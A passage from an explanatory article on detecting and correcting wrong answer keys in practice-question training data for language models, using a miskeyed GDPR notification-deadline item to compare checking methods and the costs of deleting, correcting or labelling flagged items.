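Checking every item takes a lot of work, so developers could instead estimate how accurate each practice site is. In 2015, Google researchers proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, which scores a web source by the accuracy of its facts rather than by the links to it. Their software extracted simple claims from web pages and estimated which claims were true, which sources were accurate and which apparent errors came from the extraction.

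Methods of this kind can infer accuracy from agreement. GLAD, a method from 2009, uses agreement among people who label data to estimate how reliable each person is and how difficult each item is. Land and Bikel applied it to their models' answers, and 81.5% of its top 200 items had wrong answer keys, compared with 95% for the forced-ceiling test. Copying would undermine this approach for practice sites, because sites that had copied the same mistake would agree with one another and all receive better scores.

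A developer can estimate each site's error rate by checking a sample of its answer keys on questions that the law settles. If 10 of 100 sampled keys are wrong, the site's error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If one is wrong, the rate is probably below 6%. A sample of 100 can identify a very bad site, but it can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

A site's score is weak evidence about any one item. A site with 98% correct keys would pass even if one of its mistakes was the 72-hour deadline. Dropping a site with 10% wrong keys would remove nine correct items for every wrong one.

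### The GDPR item under each method

Whether a method catches the invented item depends on how its key became wrong and how many other texts contain the same mistake.

| Fault | Models as test-takers | One model as checker | Comparison with the law | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author typed B instead of C | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it | Catches it | Can find it after a model gives the wrong answer |
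| The author confused two deadlines, but most models know the rule | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it | Catches it | Can find it after a model gives the wrong answer |
| Most models have learned the same mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Can find copies if someone recognises the answer as wrong |

Comparing the material with the law is the only method in the table that catches a widespread misconception without help. It can still fail if the search returns Article 33 instead, because a careless checker could take the 72-hour limit there as confirmation of the answer key. The checker needs to confirm both that the number appears in the GDPR and that the provision containing it covers telling customers.

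Attribution has a similar difficulty. Pages that correctly explain the 72-hour limit for telling the regulator may also have pushed the model towards its wrong answer, so they could rank high alongside the miskeyed item. If hundreds of pages contain the mistake, removing any one would make little difference, so its estimated influence could be small. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also gives redundancy and distracting text as reasons attribution performs worse.

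A change in the law creates a different problem for methods that rely on what models have already learned. If the Omnibus passes in its present form, models trained earlier would mark old answer keys that give 72 hours for notifying the regulator as correct, and new ones that give 96 hours as wrong. Comparing the keys with the law in force would avoid both errors.

### Deleting, correcting or labelling

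Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms when most items are sound. Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a 100,000-item question bank are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong keys and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 4,000 wrong keys and 4,750 right ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. If only 1.4% of the keys were wrong, the rate in MMLU, the checker would flag 1,120 wrong keys and 4,930 right ones.

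Deleting everything on the first list would cut the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 1.1%, but it would also remove 4,750 sound items. The loss hardly matters for a famous rule that thousands of pages explain, but it could leave an obscure rule with no practice questions.

Automatic correction would be worse. If the developer replaced every flagged key with the checker's answer, the 4,000 wrong keys among them might all become right, but the 4,750 correct keys flagged by mistake would become wrong. With the 1,000 errors the checker missed, the bank would contain 5,750 wrong keys, up from 5,000.

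A second check can remove most of the false alarms from the list. If an independent checker with the same error rates reviewed the 8,750 flagged items, it would flag 3,200 wrong keys and only about 240 false alarms, but 1,800 wrong keys would remain in the bank. Two language models are unlikely to be fully independent, so it would be better to use a model for one check and the text of the law for the other.

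The errors that remain may also be the most harmful. If six of ten pages about an obscure deadline give the same wrong answer, a checker that relies on agreement could flag the four correct pages. Deleting them would raise the wrong answer's share of the texts from 60% to 100%. According to the frequency argument, cleaning the data this way would make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

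Labelling keeps all the text, but in the experiments on documents marked as false, warnings did little to stop models from learning plausible claims as true. In addition, more than half of the warnings here would be attached to correct items.

If the developer has enough reviewer time, the best option is to have a person compare each flagged item with the law and correct it. At five minutes per item, reviewing all 8,750 flags would take about 730 hours. The reviewer should rewrite the explanation as well as the key, since an item that gives the answer as "without undue delay" and then argues for 72 hours would train the model on both answers. For an outdated item, adding the date on which the key was right might be enough. For a question like the one about the stolen laptop, the correction should state which facts decide the answer instead of marking a different option as certain.

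Developers also need to find copies of wrong items. Land and Bikel traced several wrong answer keys in newer benchmarks to older datasets from which the items had been copied. In one item, two people each eat four apples a day, and the test-taker must work out how many they eat in 30 days. The keyed answer is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options. Correcting the original dataset would not have changed the copy, and practice sites that reuse one another's items would have the same problem.
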